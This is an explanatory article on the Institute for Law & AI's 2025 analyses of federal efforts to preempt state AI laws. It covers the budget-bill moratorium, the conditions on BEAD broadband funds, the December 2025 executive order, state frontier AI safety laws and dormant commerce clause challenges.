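# LawAI's 2025 analyses of federal preemption and the moratorium on state AI laws

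## The attempts to stop state AI laws and LawAI's analyses of them

In the United States, both the states and the federal government can regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general AI law, but states have passed many narrower ones, on matters ranging from chatbots for children to the risk that a very capable model helps someone cause a disaster. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Lawyers call this preemption.

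In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Trump tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, either by preemption or by threatening to withhold federal money. The first attempt was a clause in a budget bill, soon known as the moratorium, that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The last was an executive order Trump signed on December 11. As each proposal appeared, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published short analyses of its legal effects and whether it would survive a legal challenge.

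### LawAI and its seven analyses

LawAI is a nonpartisan think tank with hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, it began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, whose founders worked on problems such as pandemic preparedness before focusing on AI. Its US Law and Policy team briefs legislative staff, drafts model legislation and reviews bills. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three lines of research for that team: the institutions and procedures of regulation, the computing hardware behind advanced models, and liability and insurance. The team took up preemption, which is not on that list, when the moratorium appeared and congressional staff needed help understanding it.

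Two people wrote nearly everything LawAI published on the subject that year. Mackenzie Arnold was director of US policy, and Charlie Bullock was a senior research fellow on the same team. Seven of their pieces from 2025 deal with preemption:

- In June Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, asked whether the moratorium put at risk broadband money that states had already been counting on, and whether private companies could sue to enforce it. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program.
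- On June 26 Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, asked whether those same features broke the Byrd Rule, the Senate rule that keeps provisions without a proper budgetary purpose out of certain budget bills. They wrote it as a private memo and published it afterwards.
- On June 29 Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, this time with a subtitle about the "Blackburn amendment," asked which state laws a late rewrite of the moratorium would really spare.
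- On November 20 Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, asked whether the executive branch had the legal power to do what a draft order, leaked the day before, proposed.
- On November 24 Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, asked how Congress should divide authority over AI between the states and the federal government.
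- On December 11 Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, asked what that phrase means, since preemption proposals often exempt laws of this kind without defining them.
- Later in December Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, returned to the November questions with the signed order in hand and more research done.

LawAI's analyses do not oppose federal preemption in principle. In the Lawfare essay, Bullock wrote that frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that in an ideal world the federal government would regulate it. Bullock objected there to preemption that came too early and covered too much.

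### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption takes three forms. The simplest is express preemption, in which Congress writes the preemption into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services," and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court relied on that provision to stop states from policing fare advertisements. The statute's wording also limits what is preempted. As Bullock pointed out, the Act did not preempt state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning or pilots' licenses.

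In field preemption, courts infer that federal law displaces state law because federal regulation is so extensive that it occupies a whole field. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act this way, so states may not regulate the construction and operation of nuclear plants or legislate out of concern about radiation. Many other state laws still apply to those plants.

Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), for example, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit under local law that would in effect have made airbags compulsory, because federal safety rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint.

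Field and conflict preemption require a body of federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI. Supporters of preemption therefore kept returning to Congress, which could enact express preemption.

An executive order cannot by itself preempt state law, because it is not a statute. Bullock explained in November that it can announce the administration's policy and direct federal officials and agencies. An agency's regulation can sometimes preempt state law, but generally only where Congress has given the agency power to make such a regulation. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* also concluded that the draft order would not by itself invalidate any state law. Some headlines about the signed order suggested that it did invalidate state laws.

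### From the House bill to the executive order

The House of Representatives passed the first version of the moratorium in May 2025 as part of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. This version applied directly to every state and locality. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, which supported the moratorium, explained the main exceptions. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, streamlined permits for it, or treated AI systems like any other system doing the same job. Even so, Bullock judged that the House text would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI.

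H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Its sponsors therefore didn't need Democratic votes, but the bill was subject to the Byrd Rule, and the Center for American Progress thought a freestanding ban was unlikely to survive that rule. On June 5, Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, released a version of the moratorium tied to BEAD money. Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved a rewritten text. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that states would have to choose between broadband and protecting consumers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), she said that forty state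 attorneys general opposed the moratorium.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against imitation of their voices, was one of the Republicans who objected. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights in a person's likeness among the subjects states could still regulate. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the list only made explicit an exemption already in the text. Arnold and Bullock read the new wording differently on the evening of June 29. They argued that a law on the list would be exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and that the laws Blackburn cared about fall mostly on AI. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the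 bill.

The second attempt came in November, when House leaders planned to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Trump supported the plan on social media, writing that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). Because the defense bill, unlike a reconciliation bill, could be filibustered, the sponsors needed about seven Democratic senators, and Bullock expected the effort to fail. It had apparently failed by December 3. Whitford (2025), in *Second withering of US state AI law preemption push shows losing strategy*, attributed the failure to coordinated opposition in both parties and suggested that supporters might now have to develop a federal framework to go with preemption.

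Meanwhile, the White House had prepared an executive order, which did not need Congress's approval. A draft leaked on November 19 under the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy." Three weeks later, Trump signed a version with much the same substance but a milder title, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." Bullock summarized its operative sections as follows. Section 3 directs the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state AI laws. Section 4 directs the Department of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. Section 5 directs Commerce to withhold part of the BEAD money from states with laws on that list, and directs all agencies to look for other grants they could withhold from states whose AI laws the administration lists or challenges. Section 6 directs the Federal Communications Commission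 to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 directs the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement arguing that the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts certain state AI laws. Section 8 directs two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The signed order differed from the draft in a few small ways that still mattered. It no longer attacked California's frontier AI law by name or dismissed worries about catastrophic risk as speculative. Bullock thought this lowered the chance that the administration would target that law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable." The signed order also exempted lawful state child safety laws from the bill under section 8. Sections 3 and 5 contain no such exemption, so the order does not rule out suing a state over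 such a law or cutting its grants.

### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The New Republic gave the threshold for "catastrophic" as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Bullock considered it a light law because every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires.

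New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; California allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Large developers there must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The main new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts with the California and New York laws. According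 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state disclosure and whistleblower duties take effect on January 1, 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements take effect a year later.

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, was the only state law that the signed order singled out, and it dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination (unlawful differences in treatment based on race, sex or another protected characteristic) and to complete a great deal of paperwork. According to the order, the law would force models to produce false results. Bullock thought that charge was wrong but still considered the law "pretty bad". Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, held much the same opinion of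 the law and later backed federal preemption to get rid of it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, weeks before the act was due to start on June 30. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

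Colorado lawmakers had been trying to revise the old law since 2024, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported, so the executive order alone does not explain the repeal. Federal pressure probably hastened a change that many people in the state already wanted. The Justice Department had joined a suit against the old law that spring, and a court had blocked enforcement.

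### One national rule, or room for the states

Supporters of preemption usually begin with the number of state bills. Adam Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He objected partly to the cost, at a time when the United States was racing other countries, and partly to who was making the decisions. A company that sells nationwide has to satisfy the strictest large state, so "Sacramento and Albany," in Thierer's phrase, end up making policy for everyone. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a single rule would in principle spare startups and smaller firms much of the expense of compliance, and businesses would know which rules applied to them.

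The states respond that Congress has left them no alternative. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling, and that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Republicans in the Illinois legislature supported the bill almost as solidly as Democrats did. The order also did not slow the states down much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in the year before.

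The number of bills overstates the burden on companies, however. Most never pass, and Bullock expected the vast majority of those that did to impose nothing significant on developers. The frontier laws have also turned out to be similar, so companies face less of a patchwork on frontier AI than the bill totals suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine called the California, New York and Illinois laws together a de facto national standard. That weakens the complaint about conflicting rules but lends some support to Thierer's other complaint, because three state legislatures wrote the standard rather than Congress. A June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have Congress write it instead, in exchange for preempting state laws on model development for three years.

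## Withholding broadband money from states that regulate AI

Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divided the $42.45 billion among 56 states and territories, mainly according to how many unserved locations each one had. Shares ranged from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to NTIA's former chief counsel (Weiner 2025, *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*). By the end of 2024 NTIA had "obligated" all of the money, meaning it had legally committed each share to its state. But a state could not draw on most of its share, or pay internet providers to build anything, until NTIA approved its final plan, so in June 2025 the states had received very little of the money.

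### How $500 million put $42.45 billion at risk

The Senate draft of June 25, 2025 would have added $500 million to BEAD and written the moratorium into the program's statute. Under subsection (q), the moratorium itself, a state to which NTIA committed BEAD money after enactment could not enforce laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Subsection (p) barred NTIA from committing BEAD money to a state that was violating the moratorium, starting on the date of enactment. An addition to subsection (g) let NTIA deobligate, or withdraw, "grant funds awarded to" any state that was not complying with (q).

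Bullock and Arnold agreed with the bill's supporters that (p) applied only to the $500 million and any later appropriations. Subsection (g), however, amended the existing rules on deobligation, which covered every BEAD grant, and it applied regardless of when or from which appropriation a state had received its money. A state that accepted any of the new money became subject to the ban in (q) and could lose its old grants as well if it broke the ban. Bullock and Arnold wrote that (g) "clearly and unambiguously" reached the full $42.45 billion. In their private memo on the Byrd Rule, they called this the most likely reading but not a certain one.

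Suppose a state has $1 billion in existing grants, and the new $500 million is distributed in the same proportions as the old money. The state's share is $1 billion × 500/42,450, or about $11.8 million. It accepts the money and keeps enforcing a law on automated hiring that its lawyers believe the moratorium exempts. If NTIA later decides that the lawyers were wrong, it may withdraw up to $1,011.8 million, about 86 times what the state accepted. On Bullock and Arnold's reading, the state would not be protected by having made an honest mistake. This calculation leaves out $25 million of the new money that the draft set aside for NTIA to negotiate bulk purchasing agreements. Subtracting it cuts the state's share to about $11.2 million and raises the ratio to about 90.

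Ted Cruz's committee described the moratorium as voluntary, and his office told reporters that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed it applied only to the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Bullock and Arnold argued that a state could still become subject to the moratorium after refusing the new money. NTIA could already withdraw a grant for poor performance or for wasteful or fraudulent spending. If it then reissued the grant, the money would be a new commitment made after enactment, and the moratorium would apply.

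In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Maria Cantwell applied the point to Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI. She wrote that NTIA could withdraw the money and offer it back with the moratorium attached, or give it to states that had agreed to stop enforcing their AI laws. On LawAI's narrower reading, if Utah had taken no new money, NTIA would first have needed some other ground for the withdrawal, such as poor performance. In *Senate’s Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) of the Heritage Foundation thought reissued grants might become common anyway. NTIA had just rewritten BEAD's rules and was prompting states to amend their award agreements, so the two writers found it conceivable that much of the original money could go through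 the grant process again.

### Which draft each side was reading

Some of the disagreement in June 2025 came from people reading different texts. The Senate's language changed several times in under a month:

| Draft | States under the ban in (q) | Money (p) withheld from states in breach | Money NTIA could withdraw under (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | All states | Any BEAD money committed after enactment | Any BEAD grant to a state in breach |
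| June 25 | States receiving BEAD money committed after enactment | Any BEAD money committed after enactment, arguably including states' payments to providers | Any BEAD grant to a state in breach |
| June 29 | States receiving part of the new $500 million | The new $500 million | Any BEAD grant to a state that took new money and was in breach |

The Center for American Progress argued in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that states could not escape the moratorium by turning down money. That was a sound reading of the June 5 draft, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces in full. Subsection (q) of that draft prohibited every state from enforcing AI laws and did not mention funding. The nearby funding provisions added a penalty for states that disobeyed.

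After the June 25 draft limited (q) to states that received money after enactment, the Center for American Progress stopped calling the ban universal. Its next article, *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), argued instead, as Cantwell did, that (p) might still apply to the old money. The draft covered amounts obligated for the expenditures of a state "or any other subgrantee." States had not yet committed any money to providers, so NTIA could claim that each commitment required compliance with the moratorium. Every state would also have had to certify its compliance in its regular BEAD reports, even if it had refused the new money. A state outside (q) could have certified this truthfully, but NTIA might have rejected the certification and frozen the state's funds. This reading stretches (p) further than LawAI did, but Weiner made a good point in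 its favor. If the drafters had meant only the $500 million, they could have cross-referenced the paragraph that appropriated it.

The drafters soon did that. After the Senate parliamentarian reportedly told Cruz that the approved text might break the rules, a new version appeared on June 27, and the Center for American Progress found that it dealt with nearly every funding problem the Center had raised. On June 29, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It tied (p), (q) and the certification to the new appropriation, so the ban did not apply to a state that declined the new money, and a reissued old grant no longer triggered it. But (g) still allowed NTIA to withdraw "grant funds" of any kind from a state that had taken new money and breached the ban, so the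 state in the example above would have faced the same loss as before. LawAI was therefore still right about how much such a state could lose, although Cruz was by then right about which states had to comply.

Cantwell also doubted that states would have a free choice in practice. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she objected that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could deny a state funding until the state put the new money into its broadband plan. Lutnick had added to this suspicion by announcing that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI," which a truly optional program could not do.

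### Could AI companies have enforced the ban?

Bullock and Arnold thought private companies could probably enforce the moratorium. If only NTIA could, a friendly administration might overlook a state's breach. Their reasons were that subsection (q) stated a prohibition, did not leave its application to the Commerce Department, and did not make loss of funds the only remedy. They compared the subsection to the Airline Deregulation Act, which airlines had used in *Morales*, the fare-advertising case, to win an injunction against state enforcement.

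In their later memo, Arnold and Bullock wrote that a company could ask a federal court for a declaration before the state acted, or wait for the state to sue and raise the moratorium as a defense. They expected a federal court to hear that defense if the company came from another state. That is doubtful, because federal jurisdiction over disputes between citizens of different states does not cover suits brought by a state itself, and a federal defense does not normally move a case out of state court. A state judge could still have applied the moratorium.

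LawAI's second Byrd Rule objection concerned private enforcement. To stay in the reconciliation bill, the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could meet that test, as could NTIA's right to take money back if the state broke the promise. But they argued that a company's right to block state enforcement could not, because the company was not a party to the grant, its lawsuit might come years after the state took the money, and the suit would disable a state law rather than settle anything about the grant. They proposed a sentence making denial or withdrawal of the new money the only remedy, but the June 29 text did not include one.

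Supreme Court precedent makes private lawsuits look less likely than LawAI suggested. In *Morales* the Court relied on the general power of federal courts to issue injunctions, and did not hold that the airline statute itself gave companies a right to sue. In a later case, *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), health care providers tried to force Idaho to pay them higher Medicaid rates. The Court held that the Supremacy Clause does not give anyone a right to sue, and that Congress can rule out injunction suits by implication. It found that Congress had done so for Medicaid, because the federal government could withhold money from the state and because the standard for payment rates was too vague for judges to apply. The moratorium also let the federal government withhold money from states. Its terms were probably clearer than the Medicaid standard, although its exception for generally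 applicable laws, which depended on the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden," was not much clearer.

The Supreme Court decided *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* on June 26, 2025, the day Arnold and Bullock drafted their memo. The Court refused to let a Medicaid patient use the main federal civil rights statute to enforce her choice of provider. It treated spending laws as something like contracts with states, usually enforced by cutting off the money. That reasoning fits the later drafts of (q), which bound only states that took BEAD funds. Bullock and Arnold omitted this limit when they quoted (q), which made it look more like the airline statute than it was.

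These cases do less to weaken the argument that a company could use the funding condition as a defense. A company that a state has already sued does not need its own right to sue, and the Court has let conditions in spending laws override state law before, as it did with North Carolina's claim on Medicaid patients' legal settlements in *Wos v. E.M.A.* (2013). LawAI's "probably" is therefore reasonable for companies defending themselves but optimistic for companies that wanted to sue first. The Byrd Rule objection still applies, though less strongly, because a defense would also have let parties outside the grant stop a state from enforcing its law.

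### Withholding the money by executive order

By December 2025, a different portion of BEAD money, an estimated $21 billion, was available. It was left over because NTIA's restructuring that June had favored cheaper technologies and revoked approval for "non-deployment" spending, which covers uses other than building networks, such as digital literacy programs and workforce training. Under section 5(a) of the executive order, Commerce was to issue a policy notice withholding this money from states with "onerous" AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

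Congress would have enacted the moratorium. Under section 5(a), as Bullock stressed, an agency would impose the condition by itself, and an agency can do only what a statute allows. States also could have avoided the final versions of the moratorium by declining new money, while the order threatened any state whose AI laws Commerce objected to.

The first legal issue is whether the BEAD statute lets NTIA withhold broadband money from states that regulate AI. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, argued that it does not, because nothing in the statute's structure calls for NTIA to judge a state's other laws. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and once advised the deputy commerce secretary. Congress fixed each state's share by formula. NTIA reviews whether the state's proposed "use of funds" is in the public interest,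 serves the statute's purposes and falls within a list of permitted uses, nearly all of which concern connecting people to the internet. If a state fails to use its share, NTIA must redistribute the money by the same formula.

The administration's answer, given in the order, is that AI applications need fast networks, so a patchwork of state AI laws threatens BEAD's mission. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a transparency rule for AI developers would hardly affect anyone laying cable. McGrail added that the theory has no limit, since it would also let NTIA punish states for regulating cryptocurrency because blockchains run on broadband too. The BEAD statute never mentions AI, and even if it were ambiguous, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, or before a grant condition intrudes on matters that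 states traditionally regulate.

States could also sue under the Spending Clause. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition on federal money must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states, relate to the program's purpose, violate no other part of the Constitution and stop short of compulsion. Bullock thought section 5(a) was arguably coercive, but McGrail's figures count against that. When the Supreme Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states stood to lose over 10 percent of their budgets. West Virginia, among the states most exposed to section 5(a), would face a one-time loss of about 2.8 percent of a year's budget. States have a better argument on relatedness. Kristian Stout, who supported the moratorium, had called broadband and AI "unrelated policy areas" in ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025). However,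 McGrail expected the answers on relatedness and clear notice to follow from the answer to the statutory question. A judge would reach the constitutional question only after deciding that AI policy was part of BEAD's purpose, and would then find the condition related to it.

Bullock's main precedent was a case about the Department of Transportation's requirement that states receiving its grants help enforce federal immigration law. In November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island held that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and capriciously in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Spending Clause. A higher court could still have reversed the ruling when Bullock wrote in December. But an appeal would have a limited effect on BEAD, because 47 U.S.C. § 1702(n) sends challenges to NTIA's BEAD decisions only to the federal district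 court in Washington, D.C., which is not bound by the Rhode Island court or the appeals court above it.

BEAD's statute also protects the government in ways the transportation statutes did not. Section 1702(n) requires the Washington court to uphold NTIA's decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. Section 1702(o) exempts BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. In November Bullock had listed three plausible arguments for the states, including that withholding the money was arbitrary and capricious. Because of these protections, he dropped that argument for BEAD in December and kept the other two.

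States might reply that a decision NTIA had no power to make is not a decision "under" the BEAD statute, so § 1702(n) does not apply. Bullock called this a narrow exception, and McGrail noted that the Supreme Court had recently refused to apply it in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), where another route to court existed. Judges are more reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so the states' best argument on the merits may be harder to get before a judge than a constitutional one. Bullock still gave the states "at least a decent chance."

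Section 5(b) of the order, on other federal grants, covers far more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of it. Bullock kept the arbitrary-and-capricious argument for these grants because most grant programs have no equivalent of § 1702(o). He expected most grants to be safe but thought some statutes might let an agency refuse money for almost any reason. The order set no deadline for agencies to finish reviewing their grants.

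### What has happened to the money

Commerce missed its March 2026 deadline to publish its BEAD notice. Lutnick had told senators in February that the states would still get the money, and in April he promised guidance within two months, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026). On June 30 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on tying the money to AI laws, Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported. She said only that the result would comply with the law. In September NTIA directed part of the remaining $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but it was not going to issue further guidance right away, according to Neenan (2026) in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. At the end of that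 month a bipartisan group of senators was still pressing for that guidance, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

Bullock had warned that delay alone might scare some states away from AI laws. But this delay has affected every state, so those without AI laws have gained nothing by holding back. Telecompetitor reported that about 160 state legislators from both parties asked Commerce to release the funds. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July even though it and California were then the last two states waiting for NTIA to approve their construction plans. Roth denied being told to slow California down.

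The threat is also weakest against the states the administration most wants to influence. Cochrane and Fitzhenry pointed out in 2025 that California's entire BEAD award was $1.9 billion, compared with an annual budget of around $327 billion. New York's was $664.6 million, compared with roughly $254 billion. Smaller rural states, many of them conservative, need the money much more.

A dispute over telecommunications rules gives some idea of how a state might respond to an AI condition. Dayen (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that "Condition 50" of NTIA's standard BEAD terms bars a state for 14 years from enforcing its own broadband laws against providers that receive the money. Consumer advocates urged California to turn down its $1.4 billion construction grant because they feared the state would lose its net neutrality law. California accepted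 the grant on November 3, 2026, and its utilities commission wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration gave the letter little weight.

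## Challenging state AI laws without a new act of Congress

Withholding grants puts pressure on a state but leaves its AI laws in force. To remove those laws without a new statute, the administration has to persuade a court that they conflict with the Constitution or existing federal law. The executive order assigned parts of this work to the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws as a guide. Bullock doubted that any of these efforts would overturn the laws the administration complained about most.

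### Do frontier AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule, the dormant commerce clause, appeals to opponents of state AI laws because it does not depend on a federal AI statute.

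Bullock presumed that the order referred to an argument from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) accepted that few state AI proposals openly favor local companies. But they objected that laws such as New York's RAISE Act burden the rest of the country far more than they benefit New Yorkers, and that developers cannot avoid the burden.

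Perault and Ramaswamy based their second point on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, and the Supreme Court upheld the law even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court noted that producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and could pass on at least some of the cost. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI developers lack these choices. A company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot keep it out of New York, even if its license forbids use there. It cannot write a safety policy that covers only one state, and if the model is free, it cannot pass on the cost by raising the price. A developer in Seattle that never dealt with a New Yorker might become liable because somebody else built a New York service on its model.

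They doubted the RAISE Act's benefits because it mostly required paperwork, which a malicious developer could complete while still selling a dangerous product. They also thought preparing for catastrophic harms might make products less safe if it took a small company's engineers away from routine problems.

Bullock replied that supporters of this argument often ignore the *Ross* majority and rely on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state instead of at its nearby plant in California, because the state wanted the fruit to improve the reputation of Arizona growers. The Supreme Court struck down the order. It held that a law that does not discriminate against interstate commerce and affects it only incidentally is valid unless its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court also noted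 that the order was not a safety law.

A frontier transparency law does deal with safety. It is uncertain whether published safety frameworks prevent disasters, but Bullock considered this a policy judgment that New York's legislature had already made, and he thought courts were unlikely to overrule it. The costs are also modest next to those in *Ross*, where the pork producers estimated that compliance would cost $290 million to $348 million and still lost. Frontier developers already write most of the required documents, and because the RAISE Act has a revenue threshold, much of the argument about startups no longer applies. Perault and Ramaswamy made that argument against an earlier version, which based its threshold on training costs.

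Bullock did not think every state AI law would survive a legal challenge. For example, he thought a law would probably fail if it put heavy requirements on out-of-state developers but exempted in-state developers to give them an advantage.

### How the justices divided in *Ross*

Bullock summarized *Ross* as holding that state laws are generally valid unless they purposefully discriminate against other states' businesses. The votes were less favorable to states than this summary suggests. Only three justices (Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett) thought courts could not weigh California's moral aims against the producers' costs. The other six kept the *Pike* test. Five justices, Barrett and the four dissenters, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because Barrett did not think a judge could compare that burden with the humane treatment of pigs.

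A challenge to an AI law might therefore get further than the pork case did. Barrett might find injuries and property damage easier to compare with compliance costs than animal welfare was. But if a court did weigh the two, the company would still have to show that the burden was clearly excessive relative to the law's benefits. The four dissenters in the pork case would have sent it back for a lower court to consider the *Pike* claim. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote incorrectly that the dissenters would have invalidated California's law.

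The Court has sometimes struck down safety laws under the dormant commerce clause, mostly those on trucks and trains. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required a curved mudguard on trucks while Arkansas required a straight one, so a truck could not lawfully drive through both states without changing its equipment. Frontier AI laws have not produced a conflict like that. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can satisfy both by meeting New York's shorter one. If two states required incompatible safety tests, the commerce clause argument would be much stronger.

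Perault and Ramaswamy also argued that states may not control conduct outside their borders. *Ross* weakened this argument too, because the justices refused to treat a law as almost automatically invalid merely because it has large practical effects in other states. A narrower version of the argument survives. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the prices manufacturers charged wholesalers for certain drugs in sales outside the state, if the drugs later reached a Minnesota consumer. The Seattle developer with no New York business could cite that decision. It would be much less useful to OpenAI or Google, which offer their models in New York themselves. A court could also exempt the Seattle developer without striking down the whole law.

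LawAI softened its criticism of the commerce clause argument between its two analyses. In November, Bullock called the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws named in the leaked draft. In December, he called it "legally dubious" as applied to the laws most commonly cited as targets for preemption. The change may partly reflect the larger group of laws, and he still predicted that frontier AI laws would survive. "Dubious" is the better description, given how the justices divided. Both times, he promised a fuller LawAI analysis within weeks.

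### A disclosure standard without a statute behind it

The disclosure standard that section 6 of the order asked the FCC to consider would presumably preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC would need statutory authority to adopt it, and the order did not identify any. Bullock noted that the Biden administration had tried to require reports from frontier developers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses that section, and he knew of no comparable authority for the FCC.

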